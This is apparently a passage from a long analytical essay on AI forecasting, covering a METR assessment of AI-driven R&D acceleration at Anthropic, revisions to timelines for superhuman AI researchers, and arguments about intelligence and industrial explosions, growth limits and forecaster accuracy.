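time to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians in August were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

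| Change | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.25 | Early 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Even the rows based on the most pessimistic assumptions give dates in 2030. The forecast is less robust than this suggests, because every row is calculated by assuming that uplift keeps growing exponentially until AI can do the entire job. Such growth is plausible while AI takes over routine programming, but much less certain for the last few tasks, when one thing that only people can do may hold up everything else.

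The evidence for the inputs is also poor. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put coding uplift at a factor of 1.25 and, seven months later, at a factor of 4. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one of the models, Mythos Preview, was further ahead of the trend than usual. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

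Experiments give much lower numbers than surveys. In February, METR (2026) reported a trial in which 47 newly recruited open-source developers did their tasks with or without AI. AI cut the time they took by about 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. The 1.04 in the table comes from this result, and Kokotajlo treated it as close to a lower limit. METR thought the true speedup was larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the trial. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to find participants willing to work without it.

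METR (2026) also surveyed people about how much AI raised the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain above 1 doubled about every seven months over the first year, but their forecast implies a doubling time of more than 20 months for the second. At that slower pace, an uplift of 20 times would not arrive until 2033. The value of work is not the same as coding speed, but the people who use these tools evidently didn't expect the exponential to continue. METR's own staff, who knew that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, gave the lowest figures of any group.

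Another measure is the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since Claude writes much of the code and more code isn't necessarily better code. Kwa (2026) still argued that, under any of several standard economic models, eight times as much code implies that researchers' total output had more than doubled. His argument depends on the new lines being as good and as concise as the old ones, which is in doubt, and others at METR disagreed with him.

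Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave him similar dates, but they are less independent than this agreement suggests because he guessed the inputs to all three. Brendan Halstead, a co-developer of the model, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these results too confident, and his August estimates lowered them to 60% and 80% to allow for what the model leaves out, which left a 20% chance that programming would still need people in 2035.

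### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic had set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years' progress in one. It planned to have much stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reached that point. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check.

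METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after METR's staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to long quotations in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

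The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. METR found that scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, are important to this result. Zvi points out that with only the public models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

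METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In its 2025 survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR had treated anything above three times as rapid acceleration, a pace at which each year would bring as much progress as the three years that ended with GPT-5. METR asked how likely such a pace was once AI had matched top human researchers, but Anthropic may have come near it while people still directed most of the work.

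METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October came from Anthropic's use of AI, but called this guess very uncertain. The much-quoted figure of 1.7 is based on that guess. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of this is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was.

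Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted people and did not yet make major advances by itself. Rodriguez quotes one researcher as saying that colleagues had found promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Rodriguez also reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost no research from start to finish earlier in the year and about a quarter of it, under supervision, by August.

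Employees' own estimates of uplift were far higher. In informal polls on the company's chat system, people who used the best internal model said on average that it made them 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this was because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't mean an equally faster company.

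METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within twelve months, such as a shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments, and found no major bottleneck. This bears on the second brake in the feedback argument, and would be the most important finding in the assessment if METR were sure of it. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned new details, and said it was not confident in its final view.

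Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. He agreed with many of the conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

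Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain from appearing to pull ahead. It also had a reason to report a lower number, since passing its own threshold would oblige it to act. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had written "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold already. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in its filing for the share sale that it has crossed the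 threshold.

### How solid the doubling is

The figure of 1.9 depends on the method and benchmarks used. METR tried other methods and sets of benchmarks. Most of the results were near 2, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives their range as 1.1 to 2.9.

Toby Ord read the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 19. If the larger run contributed 5 of those points, the underlying rate is 14, or 1.4 times the old one, which is also Ord's estimate. Benjamin Todd had raised a similar doubt earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that the jump might reflect an unusual increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered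 Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. That is a fair reply, but readers can't check the redacted evidence.

Another doubt is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the speedup is the company catching up with its rivals. When METR included other companies' models, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might also have tuned its models less closely to the tests than others did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who had expected public data to cast doubt on the result, was convinced by it. But the date of superhuman AI depends on the pace of the leading company, so a company doubling its pace to catch up doesn't mean that the field is moving twice as fast.

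The timing is also a problem. The scores started to rise faster in October 2025, when AI was doing much less of the research than it does now, and METR thinks other causes played a large part then. If AI's contribution has grown since then while the overall pace stayed at about twice the old one, the other causes must have faded at a matching rate, which would be quite a coincidence. It seems more likely that either the pace is still rising, for which METR saw some evidence, or AI's share is below 80%.

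The index mostly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, and work that needs judgement may not have sped up as much. The index could also miss progress. METR noted that scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster than before, even as AI has begun to settle famous open problems.

If the true speedup is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of it, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.3. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so on these assumptions the year has gone roughly as he expected. But Greenblatt said that he had been seriously wrong, and called METR's assessment a large update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

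Whether the speedup is 1.4 or 1.9 times matters a great deal for forecasts about 2027 but much less for a claim about 2046. The previous section's cautious calculation, which allowed for reliability and slower fields, gave just under 11 years at the slower doubling rate. At 1.4 times that rate, it gives less than eight.

### What the forecasters did next

The *AI 2027* team pushed its forecast dates further out in 2025, brought them closer in early 2026, and changed them little in its August update. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the team, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

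Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds within a week because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They judged that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They reached the new date in several ways:

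| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

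The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every row relies on recent data from one company. Most of the rows also extend a recent trend without including the feedback loop, and the forecasters expect further automation to bring the dates forward.

The last row deserves the most suspicion. In August, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs, fewer than 4% of the model's runs had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Keeping only those runs selects the most extreme combinations of inputs. That is the right procedure if the model was sound and events took an unlikely turn. But if the model was missing something, the remaining runs match METR's figure for the wrong reasons and are a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May,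 the date moved later, because the runs that matched only the November figure had typically been accelerating even faster.

A forecaster who trusted the August model shouldn't have moved this far. Take its 4% as the chance of a true speedup of 1.7 or more. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting what it did if the speedup was that large and a 10% chance if it was smaller. The probability that the speedup is real then rises to

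(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

If the forecaster had also allowed a one-in-four chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 50% chance of so large a speedup in that case, the starting probability would be 15.5% instead of 4%, and the same calculation would give 52%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the November revision makes sense only for people who already had serious doubts about their model. Such people should be slow to trust its new output.

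The August and November estimates are also hard to reconcile. A speedup of 1.7 in overall progress is much larger than it sounds, as Lifland and colleagues stress. If half of all progress comes from adding chips, which AI does not yet accelerate, software has to advance 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7. If software progress also grows only with the square root of research labour, because experiments need chips too, AI must be multiplying that labour nearly sixfold. In August Kokotajlo had put the uplift in coding, the part of research where AI helps most, at 2. There are three possible explanations, all of which may be partly true: he and most of his colleagues had badly underestimated the uplift, AI also helps by choosing better experiments, or the speedup is smaller than METR thinks.

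The revision is still a reasonable response to surprising evidence. METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, and reading the confidential data made them more confident in the doubling. People outside the AI Futures Project have also revised their forecasts. Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year. OpenAI, which METR did not study, says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, although a company's target is weak evidence about when it will succeed. The evidence supports a substantial chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but calling it "likely" requires accepting METR's central figure, its guess about the cause, and a trend that is barely a year old.

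A Superhuman AI Researcher would not guarantee a runaway either. It would replace human researchers, but whether progress then accelerated or slowed would depend on r. In its August update, the AI Futures Project accounted for the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm brings any benefit, which made the fastest explosions less likely. Tom Davidson's simple model of the loop, which Lifland and colleagues also used, gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software alone can sustain the explosion. If it can't, growth in factories and power stations, covered in the next section, would matter more.

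### If people slow it down

All the November dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without much deliberate slowing. Until August, some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters allowed for government intervention and others didn't, so some of the changes in their earlier dates may come from different assumptions. The November update also calls for an industry-wide pause. If governments or companies follow that advice, the forecast can't be tested.

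Some ways of slowing AI research would delay progress far more than others. Suppose a company is twelve months from building a Superhuman AI Researcher, with AI making its research 1.7 times as fast. If it stopped using AI for research and changed nothing else, the same progress would take just over 20 months, a delay of about eight months. Limits on computing power for experiments could cause a longer delay, because computing power already constrains research and cheap AI labour can't remove that constraint.

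In September, during METR's assessment, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, as The Indian Express reports, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. A short delay by one company would probably achieve much less than a joint slowdown. If a company postpones training its next model by six weeks but continues its smaller-scale research, it will start training with better algorithms than it would otherwise have had. If these make up for half of the lost time, the delay sets the company back only three weeks, and its competitors have no obligation to wait.

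## From superhuman AI to near-unlimited power

A superintelligence would start with the laboratories, power stations and factories that people had already built. The third part of the twenty-year claim is that it would go from there to being able to do nearly everything physics allows by the end of 2046. The usual argument is that AI would do research far faster than people can, and robots would build whatever the research came up with, including more robots.

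Nick Bostrom calls the end point technological maturity, which means having nearly every possible technology, so it can't arrive before the slowest important field gets there. It doesn't work well as a forecast, because nobody knows how much productivity and control over nature is feasible. A more practical test is to use the feats that Genewein and colleagues would not count on even a superintelligence to achieve: curing ageing, rearranging matter at will with nanobots, uploading human brains, building Dyson spheres, and returning the climate and wildlife to their pre-industrial state. If AI had made most of these possible by 2046, the forecast of near-unlimited capability would have been roughly right.

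### A century of research in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. People would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up progress at least this much, beginning soon after it can do as much research as all human researchers combined, unless people agree to slow AI down.

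Their argument starts from the gap between human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year, and AI research effort, which they estimate grows at least 25-fold. They get the AI figure from two yearly trends: companies' computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold. While AI does little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as people, the total grows almost as fast as AI research effort. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing by then and AI does not set off a runaway improvement in its own software, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

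To turn effort into progress, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology and α is a constant. λ is 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is 2.4 because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If S grows by 4% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which multiplies A by about 3.5 over a century.

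For progress to run ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty of research. By the end of the decade, effort must reach 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times today's level. If it rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it must reach closer to 2,750 times. In the conservative scenario, research effort grows by a factor of ten million, which MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress.

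So far the equation treats research as pure thought. Real research also needs equipment, materials and hands, and the answer depends heavily on how far thinking can replace them. The table shows how much progress a decade would bring if AI's research effort grew ten million-fold and the world's laboratories did not grow at all:

| Assumption about research | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|
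| Thinking is all it needs | 280 |
| Thinking (C) can replace laboratories (P): effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3 | 170 |
| Experiments must often wait for each other, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount | 70 |
| Thinking can't replace laboratories: effort = 1/(0.7/C + 0.3/P) | 18 |

The 280 comes from solving the original equation with smooth growth, which gives slightly less than the published figure. The second formula is the one MacAskill and Moorhouse use to allow for physical inputs. They put the third assumption in a footnote and credit it to the economist Phil Trammell. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would lower the 70 further. They concede that their case "no longer seems clear" under this assumption. The last formula is an invented example in which, with the laboratories fixed, no amount of thinking can raise research effort above 3.3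 times its starting level.

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 15, and we can't tell from history which is closer to the truth, because the number of researchers has never grown a millionfold while laboratories stayed the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people would build more laboratories because they would have so much to gain, and that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the most informative experiments. It could also reanalyse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations.

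They add that progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could provide a century's worth of advances even if medicine made no progress. This is a fair answer to doubts about the compressed century, but it doesn't support the larger forecast that nearly every possible technology will exist, because new mathematics wouldn't make up for a missing cure for ageing.

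A compressed century would also leave technology well short of maturity. If it began in 2032, the world would have by 2042 roughly the technology that people would otherwise have reached in the 2130s. The technology of 2025 would have astonished someone living in 1925, but it was nowhere near the limits of physics.

### Robots that build robots

The argument about industry does not depend on superintelligence or, at first, on new science. Today, a country gains little by building twice as many factories, because it has nobody to staff the extra ones. If robots could do the work, factories could make the robots that staff them, and output could go back into making more machines.

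A simplified economy with one product shows how fast this could go. Let a be the share of each year's output that production itself uses up in materials, energy and wear, and let k be the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. If everything left over goes into expansion, the growth rate is

(1 − a) / k.

With the invented values a = 0.3 and k = 0.7, output doubles every year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, did the equivalent calculation for 402 industries, using the American government's 2017 tables of what each industry buys from the others, and also found that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. Even with construction time included, it would double in well under two years, and making robots and chips ten times as expensive would make little difference. The present economy grows far more slowly mainly because people consume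 about four-fifths of what it produces and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate similar but slower growth, based on how long it takes to build a factory. If an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of factories are used to build more, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. They think much faster growth is possible in principle, since fruit flies can double their mass in under a week.

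Growth would be slow at first, because few robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes four years to double and two more to double again. Suppose AGI arrived at the start of 2030, the whole economy kept to that pace, and output then doubled every year. Output would be about 4,000 times today's by the start of 2046. If AGI arrived eight years later, output would have grown only 16-fold by the same date. Binder calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive. That is right if the question is whether an industrial explosion would eventually happen, but a few years matter a great deal to a forecast with a deadline.

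Even 4,000-fold growth would leave the most ambitious projects far off. People use about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, so energy use would have to double about 13 times to match that sunlight, and 31 more times to match the Sun's entire output, which a Dyson sphere would collect. In the example with AGI in 2030, industry would have completed two of those 44 doublings by 2036. It would then have to double around every three months to finish a Dyson sphere by 2046. It would also have to grow mostly in space because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

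Critics can also question whether AGI would lead to capable robots. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Binder answers that the machinery has been good enough for decades and has lacked only a competent controller. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robotic arms. Even if one task in twenty still needed a person, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That would transform the world economy, but it is only slightly more than four doublings.

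Raw materials are a smaller obstacle to growth than they look. With present solar panel designs, a hundredfold increase in energy use would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times known reserves and estimated deposits combined, so industry would have to mine lower-grade ore or find substitutes. But mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so it could become several times as expensive without slowing growth much.

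### Bounded returns to intelligence

Amodei takes a middle position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world almost at once. He finds it equally implausible that slow experiments and social obstacles would make extra intelligence nearly useless, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. He borrows a concept from economics and asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more people achieve when they add intelligence and everything else stays the same.

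*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive web page based on the essay, lists the essay's limits on those returns: the time that experiments take, missing data, the complexity of some systems, the people who must take part or agree, and the laws of physics. Even so, Amodei expected AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, about the same pace as MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century. He differs from them over what would come next. In a footnote, he accepts that AI will probably keep getting smarter quickly but expects factors other than intelligence to limit how much this adds.

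**Fixed time.** If a share s of a project's duration can't be shortened and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. When cells growing and patients responding take up 40% of the time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 2.5 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, waiting can take up at most 10%. Amodei's forecast for biology therefore assumes that AI would also cut the waiting, for example by running many experiments at once or designing experiments that each settle more questions.

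Ageing is a hard case for that assumption, because showing directly that a treatment adds thirty healthy years takes about thirty years, unless scientists find an early measurement that reliably predicts the result.

**Chaos.** In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only ten doublings, or twenty days. Economies and societies may be at least as hard to predict, and they also react to forecasts. But getting results doesn't always require prediction, since an engineer can heat a house without knowing next month's weather.

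**Computation.** The time needed to solve some problems exactly seems to double with each added element, so a computer a billion times as fast can handle only about 30 more elements. Genewein and colleagues note that these limits usually describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well in practice. Beliefs about which problems are hard may also be wrong. Their list of AI's feats of 2026 includes candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long a family of such problems must take.

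**Physical law.** No signal travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. How much room for improvement such limits leave depends on the machine. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, an online discussion, a sceptic observes that electric motors, pumps and power lines already work at around 90% efficiency. A 90% efficient motor can improve by only a ninth. A critic calls those examples cherry-picked. The theoretical maximum efficiency of a heat pump, which moves heat instead of making it, is about 3,000% when it is 10°C colder outside than in.

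None of these limits rules out any of the feats in the test. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from their list of fundamental limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole brain. A reader of Amodei's essay, in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, also doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks. This is a good objection to a firm ceiling on progress, but someone who predicts maturity by 2046 has to go much further and expect ways round almost all of the obstacles, in almost every field, in time for people to use them.

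### Law, consent and slow adoption

Some of the delay comes from people's decisions, which a more capable AI can't simply remove. After Pfizer announced the main trial results for its Covid vaccine in 2020, the American regulator's advisory committee took almost a month to meet. One possible reason is a rule requiring 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that one way to get a hundred times today's energy is to cover 2% of the oceans with solar panels. That would need the agreement of many governments.

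Binder replies that refusing the factories in one place would only move them elsewhere. A country that banned them would fall behind one that did not, and even if the United States and China agreed on a ban, every other country would have to follow it. In an interview, Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, he says he would still expect roughly annual doubling under heavy regulation. Competition does make a permanent worldwide ban hard to imagine, but it is less effective at preventing delay, because the first country to allow robot factories would still have to build them, obtain chips from abroad and persuade people to live next to them.

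The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the argument from slow adoption furthest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did. In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this view, AGI would have profound effects, but they would be no greater than those of the internet or the smartphone and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions.

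Past technologies support their view about speed. Electric power, cars and personal computers each took decades to clearly raise productivity, because companies had to reorganise around them. Binder answers that AGI would spread more like a supply of skilled workers than like a machine, since skilled workers can take over existing jobs without the company reorganising. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

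Falling prices help his case. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years, so nearly everyone could afford what only a few companies can do now. For office work, the price argument seems stronger than the historical comparison. It is much weaker for power stations, hospitals and mines, where concrete and equipment are the expensive parts and people's trust is also needed.

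Someone can expect slow adoption and still think that AI will eventually matter more than any earlier technology, but the twenty-year claim requires fast adoption. If AGI arrived in 2030 and took as long as electricity to reshape industry, the deadline would pass before the largest effects began.

### How large an effect forecasters expect

Forecasters who are asked only for a date don't have to say how much AI will change. In the spring 2026 round of its expert panel, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to compare technologies by their effect on society. These are the average probabilities:

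| Rank in 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Anything lower | 30% | 34.5% |

Only the top rank could include near-unlimited capability, but it also includes much smaller advances. The rise of humans was an enormous event, yet people had no metal tools for most of their history. The 11% chance of the top rank is therefore closer to an upper limit on the chance the average expert would give to technological maturity by 2040. The figure for 2046 would be somewhat higher.

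Experts' and superforecasters' estimates had risen since the summer of 2025. Among panelists who answered both times, the experts' average rank rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed.

The experts' forecasts of AI's impact don't fit well with their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. They gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher by 2040, but their AGI dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. Perhaps they think AI could equal agriculture without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI. It is also easier to give high odds to a label like "millennium" than to a date that can turn out wrong.

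Growth rates are harder to be generous with. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, much as LEAP had done. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave this a 14% chance. Respondents then forecast American economic growth for the late 2040s, both overall and assuming rapid progress:

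| Group | Overall forecast, per year | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

One forecast is for growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in twenty years, while Binder's automated economy doubles in one year. Both forecasts assume machines that can do most of what people do, so the difference in growth has little to do with how good AI will be.

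The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises the economists' written reasons, which include slow and uneven adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some pointed out that no advanced economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. That precedent is weak evidence here, because no past economy could manufacture workers.

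Part of the gap may arise because the economists were forecasting GDP, which counts goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. When machines make something very cheaply, its share of GDP can shrink even as production rises sharply. This happened to American farming, which is now less than 1% of GDP. But the obstacles the economists listed would also slow the building of factories, so the choice of measure can't account for most of the gap.

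Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16.1% of it, compared with only 0.3% for disagreement about how likely rapid progress was. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were cited less often than those who did not. Still, response bias would have to be very large to reverse a ratio of more than fifty to one.

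The same pattern appeared in the 2022 persuasion tournament, where superforecasters thought AGI likely this century and explosive growth very unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls people who think this way "economic skeptics". They disagree about when the technology will arrive but expect it to transform the economy in the 2040s at the earliest.

### A chain of probabilities

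Multiplying the probabilities of the claim's three parts shows how much each part contributes to the disagreement. The probabilities below are invented and are for the end of 2046. The doubter resembles the economic sceptics, who take AI itself seriously.

| Step | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives | 90% | 50% |
| Superintelligence arrives, if human-level AI does | 90% | 40% |
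| Technological maturity arrives, if superintelligence does | 50% | 1% |
| **All three** | **41%** | **0.2%** |

The believer's final probability is about 200 times the doubter's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.8 for human-level AI, 2.25 for superintelligence and 50 for technological maturity. If the doubter adopted the believer's estimates for human-level AI and superintelligence, the doubter's final probability would rise from 0.2% to 0.8%. Adopting only the believer's estimate for maturity would raise it to 10%.

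A different doubter who put human-level AI at 5% but agreed with the believer about everything after it would end up at 2%, and the two would disagree only about human-level AI. Such doubters are now a minority among AI researchers who answer surveys. These researchers' latest combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042. Few of the surveys also ask about technological maturity.

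The gap narrows if the prediction is a century's worth of progress instead of maturity. If the believer gives that an 85% chance after superintelligence and the doubter gives it 15%, their totals become 69% and 3%, a ratio of 23. Being convinced of the compressed century therefore may not justify the same confidence in near-unlimited power.

The probability of maturity also depends on how much time is left. If maturity takes exactly ten years from the first superintelligence, superintelligence must exist by the end of 2036 to produce it before the deadline. If superintelligence arrives before 2047, the believer might put the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 at 67%, and the doubter at 20%. Their probabilities of maturity would then differ about threefold, even if they agreed completely about what a superintelligence could achieve. For a difference close to fiftyfold, they must disagree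 about how long it takes to turn intelligence into working technology.

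## How forecasts made since 2020 compare with events

It is too early to judge predictions of near-unlimited technology by 2046, but forecasters have made hundreds of smaller predictions about AI since 2020, and the dates for many of these have passed. On technical problems with checkable answers, AI has mostly progressed faster than people expected, in one case by decades. Its effect on jobs and economic growth has been small, as most forecasters expected, though several company leaders expected a larger one.

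### Keeping score

In the 2022 persuasion tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had said 2.3% and subject experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) are

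- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84.

An uninformed forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25. By that measure the two groups were about equally wrong, although the experts had thought a gold medal almost four times as likely. The log score, −ln p for an event that happens, separates them more clearly, at 3.8 and 2.5. Either score on a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because someone who gives 2.3% to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect about two of them to happen.

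Forecasts of a quantity usually come with an interval, and an 80% interval should contain the outcome four times out of five. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared many groups' forecasts with events and also checked his own. Three of the five outcomes he had forecast fell inside his intervals. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about 26% of the time, so five questions are too few to tell whether he was overconfident.

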